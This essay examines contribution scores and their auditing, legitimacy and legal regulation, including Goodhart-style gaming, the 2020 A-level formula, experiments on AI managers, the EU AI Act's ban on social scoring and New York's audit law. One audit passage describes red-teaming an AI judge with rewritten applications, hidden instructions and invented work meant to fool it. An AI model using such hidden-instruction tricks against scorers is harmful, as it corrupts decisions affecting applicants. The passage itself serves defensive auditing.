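People who game a score usually know that it differs from what they care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more worried about people who forget the difference. His article *Value Capture* describes how someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, which starts to guide their decisions instead. Someone might start wearing a fitness tracker to improve their health and end up caring mostly about their step count. A student might take up a subject out of curiosity and come to think mainly about grades.

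Nguyen's concern applies even when nobody cheats and the score is fairly accurate. People normally adjust their values as they learn what suits their own lives. A historian who adopts her university's score as her goal does less of this, and the score's designers chose it partly because it made thousands of people easy to compare. If every historian adopted the same goal, fewer people would notice what it omitted.

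One reply to Nguyen is that clear targets often help people do good work. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people with specific, difficult goals usually outperform people who are told to do their best. A score can also introduce someone to an activity they later value for other reasons, as when a person takes up running to increase their step count and comes to love it. Nguyen himself admires games, where a simple score lets players become absorbed in a goal for an evening. But a researcher whose job depends on a score can't easily stop pursuing it, the way a player can when the game ends.

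An institution could suspend the score for a year and see whether people's behaviour changes. If teachers went back to mentoring as soon as the bonus for test results stopped, they had probably been responding to the money. If they kept drilling students for tests, they might have adopted test results as their own goal, although habit or fear that the bonus would return could also explain it.

### How to audit for gaming

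An auditor can start with a held-out measure, one that nobody is rewarded for. *Goodhart Taxonomy* compares this to the data that programmers set aside to test a model after training it. If a school pays bonuses for results on one mathematics test, the auditor can give a random sample of pupils another test on the same material. If average results rise by ten points on the bonus test and two on the other, most of the improvement probably doesn't reflect better mathematics. The auditor should compare whole classes over time rather than only the top scorers, who would do less well on a second test even if nobody had gamed the first.

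Next, the auditor can look for bunching at thresholds. Suppose past results suggest that about 40 applicants should get each score between 46 and 53, and the pass mark is 50. If the auditor finds 10 applicants with 48, 12 with 49 and 98 with 50, about 58 people seem to have moved up to the pass mark. Some may have gamed the score, some may have worked harder, and a kind examiner may have rounded others up. The auditor also learns little from bunching about who deserved to pass. When the foundation raised its pass mark to 54, the people who paid to reach exactly 54 all merited the fellowship.

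Another warning sign is that scores grow much faster than the outcomes they are supposed to predict, as when programmers' activity rose far more than their releases did. The auditor should choose the outcomes before seeing the results and allow for delay, since better research can take years to produce a better treatment.

Reviewing a small number of randomly chosen files in depth can find problems that no statistic reveals. The reviewer reads everything in each file, checks the original records and talks to people who know the work. If 50 of 1,000 files contain serious gaming, a random review of 50 files has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only ten files contain it, the chance falls to about 40%. The files should be chosen at random because people can learn to avoid whatever normally triggers a review, and because reviewers who follow their suspicions may investigate some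 groups more than others.

If the scorer is an AI judge, the auditor can also send it red-team submissions, which are test cases designed to fool it. One might be a real application rewritten in the style the judge scores highest, with no new achievements added. Others could contain harmless hidden instructions or describe work that never took place. The auditor should compare the score gained by rewriting with the gap between winners and losers. A gain of 0.45 points matters little if the winners lead by three points, but it could decide most cases if they lead by 0.2. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* describes how to build such tests from public papers, so the auditor can use new examples each time.

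### Should the formula be secret?

Secrecy makes gaming harder, at least for a while. Parents can't buy the right number of books if they don't know the school counts them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that an employer might avoid some gaming by not telling staff which metrics it uses. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out by seeing who succeeds.

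A partly leaked formula can be less fair than a public one. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Authors outside those groups had to compete without the tips. In the fellowship example, a secret formula might raise group A's costs from £300 to £400 a point and group B's from £600 to £1,500, because only group A knows former winners.

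Secrecy also prevents people from finding mistakes in their own scores, as Houston's teachers discovered. A nurse who doesn't know that her hospital counts chart entries can't object that the count misses her work or includes someone else's entries. She also can't improve in the ways the hospital wants. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when a score affects someone's livelihood, and weaker when it only filters spam.

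Scorers could copy examination boards, which publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. A foundation could tell applicants what it counts, how much weight each item gets and what its records contain about them. It could keep secret which files it will review in depth and which held-out measure it will use that year, and publish both afterwards. It would have to change the measure regularly, because applicants would start preparing for the old one.

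## Does anyone have the right to rank people's contributions?

Even if an auditor could find no bias in a scoring system and nobody had learned to game it, people could still ask why its operator should judge them. A decision-maker has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept its rulings even when those rulings go against them. A football referee has legitimacy during a match, but a spectator does not, even one with a better view of every foul.

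### The case for a public score

The argument for scoring people publicly has three premises:

1. Human judges are inconsistent and favour people they know.
2. Markets pay nothing for much of the most useful work.
3. A score could distribute goods by something other than money.

If all three are true, a well-designed score might reward people more fairly than judges and markets do now.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. One conference committee rejected more than half the papers that another accepted, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Rules meant to prevent favouritism can fail. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold published an analysis of 114 fellowship applications to Sweden's Medical Research Council. Applicants with a link to a committee member scored higher than equally productive applicants without one, even though the council barred members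 from scoring applicants they were linked to.

When many judges make different mistakes, someone rejected unfairly by one can try another. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on one scorer with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5. Real employers share some prejudices, so the true difference is smaller, but a single public score would take away the second chances people have now.

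The second premise is also true. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, and that women do about three-quarters of it. However, a government can reward this work without ranking anyone. Britain gives credits towards the state pension to people who care for someone for at least 20 hours a week. Carers can claim them without showing that they contribute more than anyone else.

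Jens van 't Klooster defends the third premise in *A Dystopian Future?* (Orgad and Reijers, 2019), a collection of short essays on social credit. He argues that markets mostly reward skill at anticipating prices, often pay little to people who work diligently all their lives, and pass on advantages people got from their parents. He says a score could reward any reliably measurable behaviour, in proportions that citizens choose democratically. He answers the objection that no score gives people what they morally deserve by arguing that philosophers who defend markets don't expect markets to do this either.

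Wealth can again affect such a score, as it did when a villager near Rongcheng earned 30 points by donating a television. Van 't Klooster also accepts that China's schemes raised serious concerns about appeals, surveillance and opaque rules, but he blames the political institutions around the score rather than the score itself. The two are hard to separate, because a score can damage the institutions that are supposed to correct it. In Rongcheng, for instance, residents could lose points for petitioning about local officials.

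### Objections to any ranking

Some objections to ranking people would apply even if wise humans did it instead of AI. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a free society should reward people for the value of their results to others, because nobody can judge a stranger's merit. Suppose two plumbers mend identical leaks, one in ten minutes and the other after a day's struggle. Their customers can see that the repairs are equally good, but to compare the plumbers' merit, a judge would have to know how hard the job was for each of them and whether they had made good use of their chances to learn.

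An AI system that had followed both plumbers for years might know far more about this than any official could. That weakens Hayek's argument from ignorance but not his argument from freedom, which is that people who depend on an authority's opinion of their merit have to do what the authority thinks they should, even when they know better. Hayek also thought that poor people would find life harder to bear in a society that treated income as proof of merit, and a low score from a well-informed judge could be even harder to bear.

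John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve their natural talents or the families they grow up in, and that even their willingness to make an effort depends partly on their upbringing. If he is right, a high score can't show that somebody deserves more than others in any deep sense. Robert Nozick replied that people can deserve what they achieve with talents they did nothing to deserve. Even on Rawls's view, scores could serve another purpose. He allowed unequal rewards when they benefit the worst-off, so a hospital could rank applicants to find the best surgeon and pay her well, as long as it didn't claim that the others deserve less from life.

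Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that each kind of good should be distributed for its own reasons. Medical care should go to the sick, and public offices to qualified people. On this view, money causes injustice when it buys success in every sphere. A general contribution score would have the same fault, since a resident of Rongcheng could turn volunteering into easier loans and a better chance of a hospital job. Walzer's objection is much weaker against a poetry prize that brings its winner only a reputation for good poetry.

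People do accept some exchanges between spheres. The American government adds five or ten points to eligible veterans' scores when they apply for many federal jobs, and many Americans think the country owes veterans this advantage. Walzer's principle can't settle every case, because people disagree about what each good is for. But the government can defend this exchange separately, as gratitude for military service. A score that converts every good deed into every kind of advantage is much harder to defend.

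Elizabeth Anderson is a relational egalitarian, a philosopher who thinks equality is mainly about how people treat one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she criticised theories that would compensate people for bad luck in their talents. She imagined a state agency sending people cheques with letters explaining that they had little to offer that others valued. The money might help, but the state would be officially telling them that they were inferior. Publishing a person's low contribution score would also mark them as inferior, without giving them any money.

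Not every ranking damages equal standing in this way. Someone who comes last in a chess tournament or fails a driving test is still an equal citizen. Wessel Reijers, who argues against van 't Klooster in the same collection, says social credit is different because it combines many kinds of behaviour into a judgment of who someone is, and rates them as a citizen rather than as a driver or a customer. He also thinks such scores undermine the virtue they are meant to promote, because people start doing good deeds for the points and a predetermined list of approved acts encourages conformity. Van 't Klooster answers that markets shape people's characters too. That is true, but people can ignore the market in their spare time without being officially graded for it.

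### Objections to ranking by AI

A country could decide that a public body may rank people for some purpose and still object to a machine doing it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, because a decision is legitimate only if people can take part in making it and can understand it, and algorithms make both harder. The argument adapts one by David Estlund about rule by experts, which holds that even if a small group would make better decisions than everyone else, it would need to justify its power with reasons other people could understand.

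Danaher thinks people need more than a general description of an algorithm's purpose. If software picks them for a tax audit, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just be told that it finds likely tax evaders. He sees three obstacles: operators keep their systems secret, it is often impossible to tell why a system that learns from data produced a given result, and many programs interact in ways that no single person follows. He doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of algorithms, which may produce better results than officials and may be less biased. He thinks governments have to weigh these benefits against the loss of understanding.

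*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the duties that decision-makers owe the public. A city could time its traffic lights using a model that nobody fully understands without wronging anyone. Houston's teachers had a much stronger complaint, because secrecy stopped them from contesting scores that could get them fired.

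Opacity also counts against some human rankings, because committees can hide or invent their reasons. The clearest difference between a committee and an AI system is that the committee's members can answer for what they did. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI experts on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility, leaving people harmed by a decision to confront a faceless entity.

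He also said that putting somebody on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risks reducing them to a piece of data, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must therefore stay under effective human control. He did not discuss contribution scores in the speech, but his principle would cover some of them, such as the grades in Meritown that exposed people to police monitoring. It would not obviously cover a score that decides who wins a research grant.

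### Should AI decide what to reward?

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how much authority AI should have. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Amodei added that the systems' judgment could derive from human values.

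Such an economy would depend on something very like a contribution score. Deriving the score from human values would not settle what it rewards, because people's values conflict, as the raters' values did over Nadia's whistleblowing.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood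 by Mills's article, which it had published.

The three executives' stated positions are closer than the argument makes them seem, since all three reject government by AI. But scoring people doesn't fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. An AI system that marks an essay is completing a task. If a government uses its marks to decide who may study medicine, the system also gains some power over people's lives, even though its work hasn't changed.

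### England's 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most English universities use to choose students. In 2020 the government cancelled them because of the pandemic and told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For classes of more than 15, Ofqual's formula did not use the teachers' grades. It took the school's results from the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

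Suppose the formula predicted that a school's 20 chemistry pupils would get two As, seven Bs, ten Cs and one fail. The pupil ranked tenth would get a C and the pupil ranked last would fail, whatever their teachers thought of their work. Nobody could get an A\*, the highest grade, however good they were.

Ofqual had a reasonable defence of its formula. The teachers' generous grades would have raised the share of A and A\* grades from about 25% to about 38%, while the formula raised it only to about 28%. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, the formula predicted the exact grade roughly 60% of the time in a typical subject and was seldom wrong by more than one grade. Ordinary marking has errors too, and in 2018 Ofqual estimated that a candidate in English literature had only a 58% chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given.

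The results came out on 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' grades. The formula gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, which are more common in private schools, and the share of top grades rose more in private schools than in state comprehensives. Pupils protested outside the education ministry. Four days after the results, the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's.

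The problem was that the formula's accuracy across the country gave an individual pupil no reason to accept her own grade. She couldn't change her school's past results, however hard she worked, and she couldn't challenge her place in the teachers' ranking. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. The formula didn't use AI in the modern sense, and secrecy can't explain the public's reaction, because Ofqual published a report of more than 300 pages on how the formula worked. Ofqual also had a mandate from a minister and had received more than 12,000 responses to a public consultation.

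The new rule was bound to be more popular because it lowered no pupil's grade, so its popularity doesn't by itself show that the public trusted teachers more than a formula. To find out whether people object to the judge or to the result, researchers need to vary the two separately.

### When do people accept an algorithm's judgment?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, did this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system they would rather be judged by. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system:

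| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, rather than AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, rather than AI alone | +25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, rather than 30% | +28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
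| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Participants valued appeals almost equally at every error rate, and the data ruled out a change of more than three percentage points. The same was broadly true of opting out and of bias audits. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common, since a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants leaves three times as many errors to fix as one that wrongly rejects 10%. People may value being able to challenge a decision for its own sake. They may also have assumed that a worse system would have worse appeals, because the researchers didn't tell them how well the appeals worked.

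These choices were between imaginary employers, so nobody's job was at stake. People also sometimes prefer an algorithm. In seven studies published in 2022, Arthur Jago and Kristin Laurin found that people were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought a human might discriminate against them. In a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, workers who believed an algorithm had assigned their tasks thought the process was fairer and worked faster than those who believed a person had. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews research showing that people accept machines more readily for calculation and prediction than for moral judgments. People could see a contribution score as either a prediction or a moral judgment, depending on whether its operator presents it as a forecast or as a verdict on someone's worth.

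Praise from a machine may also mean less than praise from a person. In 2022 Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported that people were less pleased by a favourable decision from an algorithm than by one from a person. For unfavourable decisions, it made little difference who had decided. An AI judge may therefore be less useful to an institution that wants to honour its best teachers than to one that only wants to filter applications.

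*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real evaluations and real pay. The researchers hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers thought their treatment just as fair and stayed just as motivated.

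Human managers lost goodwill when they rated workers' skill lower than the workers did, but the rule-based AI lost much less. Workers may have seen a low rating from a machine as impersonal rather than disrespectful. But a second AI, which had learned from other people's ratings of recorded games, paid 60% less than the human managers, and its workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated. The workers were mostly young men who couldn't talk to one another, and the experiment lasted about 40 minutes, so employees might react differently to a year of low ratings.

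The human managers rated 46% of performances as advanced, which may have been too generous, since only 31% of workers rated themselves that highly. But the rule-based AI gave that rating just 1% of the time. Workers who accept such a manager may be accepting bad judgments because the system seems impartial. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation" and suggest that audits check whether a system suppresses complaints that would normally restrain an employer.

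Whether people accept a ranking system is poor evidence of whether it is legitimate. Most Chinese people who approved of social credit had no experience of a city scheme, and opposition to AI in the REF was strongest among people who didn't use AI. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish between compliance, trust and legitimacy, which are easy to confuse in a survey. An employee may follow a system because the rules require it, without trusting it. She may also trust its advice without accepting that it has any right to decide what she does.

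### How to audit legitimacy

An auditor can't settle the dispute between van 't Klooster and his critics, but they can check whether the people whom a scorer ranks have some control over it:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Who set the standard, and by what mandate? | Trace each criterion to the people who chose it and the law, vote or contract that gave them the power |
| Do people get the real reasons? | Change the record in line with a stated reason and run the scorer again |
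| Do appeals succeed? | Count appeals and successes, then review some decisions that nobody appealed against |
| Can people refuse? | Compare what happens to those who refuse with what happens to similar people who agree |
| Who can switch the scorer off? | Ask that person to do it for a day |

A formal mandate is not enough if the people affected had no influence over the standard. Suining's officials consulted the public before they started scoring, yet few residents seemed to have heard of the scheme. The auditor can list the objections raised in a consultation and check which ones changed anything. Rules that protect the people who wrote them, such as Rongcheng's penalties for petitioning, deserve special attention.

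An AI judge's reasons need testing because it can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its verdict. Suppose it tells an applicant for a community fellowship that she lost because she lacked leadership experience. An auditor can add two years of leadership experience to a copy of her application and have the AI score it. If her score barely changes, and the same happens with other applicants who got that explanation, lack of leadership experience probably wasn't the real reason. The auditor should compare scores as well as who wins, because fixing one weakness may not be enough to win a fellowship.

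Appeal statistics can make a bad system look good. Suppose a foundation rejects 1,000 people, 40 appeal, and 20 win. The 50% success rate suggests that reviewers take appeals seriously. But if an auditor checks 100 of the other 960 cases at random and finds ten wrongful rejections, there are probably about 96 among the 960, and appeals corrected only 20 of about 116 mistakes, or 17%. A low success rate could mean that the scorer is accurate or that reviewers agree with it even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues' participants valued appeals without knowing how well they worked, so an operator could win people's approval with an appeals process that changes almost no decisions.

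A right to refuse can also disappear in practice. Suppose landlords ask tenants to voluntarily share a score between 0 and 100, and scores are spread evenly. If nobody reveals a score, a landlord can assume that each tenant has about 50, so everyone above 50 gains by revealing theirs. The landlord then assumes that those who refuse average 25, so everyone above 25 gains by revealing theirs too. This continues until refusing suggests a very low score. Refusal is safe only if the landlord can't see who refused, or if nobody may ask for the score.

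Finally, the power to switch off a scorer depends on having something to replace it. Yasseri and colleagues describe how AI recommendations gain authority once they become default assignments that staff must justify overriding. This makes the system harder to stop, even though it hasn't improved. The British government could abandon Ofqual's formula in four days because teachers had already submitted grades for every pupil. A foundation that had dismissed all its human assessors would have no such alternative, so foundations should keep some assessors and have them judge part of every round without the AI.

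## What does the law allow, and have required audits worked?

A foundation that keeps human assessors alongside its AI judge can later dismiss them. Applicants can insist on a human assessor only where the law gives them that right. European law bans some kinds of scoring and regulates many others, while Americans who challenge a score mostly have to show that it discriminated against them.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

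The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some social scoring since 2 February 2025. The first draft banned only "trustworthiness" scores used by or for public authorities (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final ban, in Article 5(1)(c), also applies to companies. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the Act.

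The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out three conditions, and a practice must meet all of them to fall under the ban:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. Its purpose or actual use is to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
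3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. The Commission reads most of the terms broadly. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health and performance at work. Worse treatment doesn't have to cause harm, so singling someone out for an extra inspection can be enough. The ban can still apply if the operator buys the score from another company, or if a human makes the final decision but the AI's score plays a sufficiently important part in it.

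The first condition is that the scoring be done by an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which requires such a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A fixed points table that a clerk could apply by hand probably doesn't do that. A European town that copied Suining's list of deductions might therefore not break this article, though it would face other laws on privacy and equality.

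### A city, an employer and a research funder

In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles Rongcheng's system, a municipality uses AI to score its residents' trustworthiness. It marks them down for volunteering too little, returning library books late and putting rubbish out on the wrong day, then withdraws benefits from low scorers or puts them under surveillance. The ban covers this because the penalties are out of proportion to the behaviour.

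A city that only gives rewards could still violate the ban. The Commission notes that favouring some people means treating others less favourably. Bologna's planned wallet would probably be legal if it only added up points for bus trips and exchanged them for small discounts. The ban would probably apply if an AI system instead rated how civic-minded residents were and the city gave high scorers priority for social housing.

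Next, consider a warehouse that uses AI to rank its pickers on a year of scanner data and gives the fastest ones a bonus. This meets the second condition, but not the third, because the data come from the same job and a bonus is a proportionate reward. The Commission also lists "specific employee evaluations" among the practices that the Act doesn't ban as such, provided they are lawful. The answer could change if the employer added data from workers' social media accounts. It could also change without any outside data if the employer dismissed people over a few short pauses, since disproportionate treatment is enough on its own. (Another part of Article 5 bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.)

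An AI judge that grades a single research paper evaluates a piece of work rather than a person over time, so it probably doesn't meet the second condition. A score based on ten years of somebody's papers probably does. But a funder that uses this score to award research grants is using it in the context the data came from. The score would be much harder to defend if a city used it to allocate nursery places. The ban protects people rather than organisations, so it usually doesn't cover a department's grade unless the grade combines evaluations of individuals and directly affects them.

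The Commission also excludes average star ratings from customers, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate people in a way that meets all three conditions. Credit scores based on relevant financial data are also legal if they comply with consumer law.

None of the three conditions requires a score to be valid. A hospital could use AI to rank Ben above Ana because he logs more chart entries, and give him a slightly larger bonus, without engaging in social scoring. The ban mainly limits what an operator can do with a score, and other laws have to deal with inaccurate scores.

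### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

The Act permits many other scoring systems but classes them as high-risk. These include AI that helps employers choose, promote, monitor or dismiss workers, AI that marks students, and most credit scoring. Suppliers must manage the risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. The high-risk list doesn't mention research grants, so it may not cover a funder's AI judge. But a university that used the same judge's grades to decide whom to promote would be using a high-risk system.

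These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow were late. Only one had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay lets employers rank workers without these safeguards for another 16 months.

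The amendments left the ban on social scoring unchanged but removed one obstacle to checking a scorer for bias. To compare how a system treats different ethnic groups, an auditor may need to know people's ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a lets more organisations, including employers that run high-risk systems, use this data to detect and correct bias if no other data would suffice. It doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Organisations that use the data must not share it with other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect people's privacy but could make it harder for an outsider to repeat the test.

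Regulators have been able to enforce the social scoring ban since August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that no regulator had announced any action under it. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing and other industries. A ban can deter people without producing any cases, but no ruling yet shows where a court would draw the line between a proportionate reward and a banned one.

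### Automated decisions under data protection law

People in the EU have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

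The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit scores count as automated decisions when lenders rely on them heavily, partly to avoid a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted, the credit agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The same rule would apply to a company that sold contribution scores to employers who relied on them heavily, even if a manager signed every rejection letter.

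In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how different data about her would have changed the outcome, which is similar to how an auditor tests a stated reason.

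If a company argues that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A rule like this could have helped Houston's teachers when SAS refused to disclose its code.

It is harder to say how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. A lower court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had made the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In a related ruling, the appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to assign rides and set fares. Another court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving two drivers the information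 it owed them.

Under this approach, an employer answering a complaint about a dismissal has to show what the manager who approved it knew, what they checked and whether they could have decided differently. Naming the manager isn't enough, so Meta's statement that people chose whom to lay off would not be a complete answer.

### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter than the GDPR for companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. The GDPR sometimes lets a company automate a dismissal if it offers human review afterwards, but the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end somebody's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

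Platforms must also tell workers which kinds of data and behaviour their systems use and how much weight the main factors have. They may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Workers can take their ratings to another platform, which would make it easier to leave one that treats them badly. However, a driver who expects five stars from every satisfied passenger may move to a platform where customers use the scale differently.

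At least every two years, platforms have to evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they have to take steps such as changing the system or switching it off. This is a form of compulsory audit, although the platform carries it out itself.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Commission will need time to establish how many of the 27 met the deadline, because it has to check whether the laws that governments report cover everything in the directive. In a country that is late, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but can still use the GDPR. The directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouses or offices, even if their software ranks people in the same way.

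### American law

The United States has no general ban on social scoring and no federal equivalent of Article 22. Some narrower laws offer similar protections. For example, lenders must give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, and Houston's teachers could rely on the constitutional right to due process because they were government employees.

People who lose a job or promotion because of a score can also bring a disparate impact claim. They must first show that a particular practice puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage, but they don't have to prove that anyone intended this. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method that would have done less harm.

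Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, is using this approach against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. The case could make a supplier legally responsible for its scoring software's effects across many employers, which no single rejected applicant could observe.

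Private lawsuits matter more now because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the laws that let individuals sue.

States have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which makes plaintiffs more likely to find the records they need to prove a case. It also lets courts consider whether an employer tested its system for bias.

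These laws protect people as members of particular groups. If an employer marked down applicants who had returned library books late, and this affected all groups equally, those applicants would usually have no discrimination claim. The EU's ban could still apply, because the unjustified treatment it covers doesn't have to involve a protected characteristic.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was one of the first laws to require employers to audit hiring algorithms for bias. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later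 ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50% of one group and 20% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though someone could sue. The law also doesn't require tests for age or disability bias.

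For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss discrimination among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so both groups have an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50 scorers, and 40 of them are men, it has selected 8% of the men and 2% of the women, which is an impact ratio of 0.25 for women.

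Few employers seem to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law applies only if the tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only when its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the human's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, and outsiders can't easily check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that the employer is ignoring the law or that the law doesn't apply.

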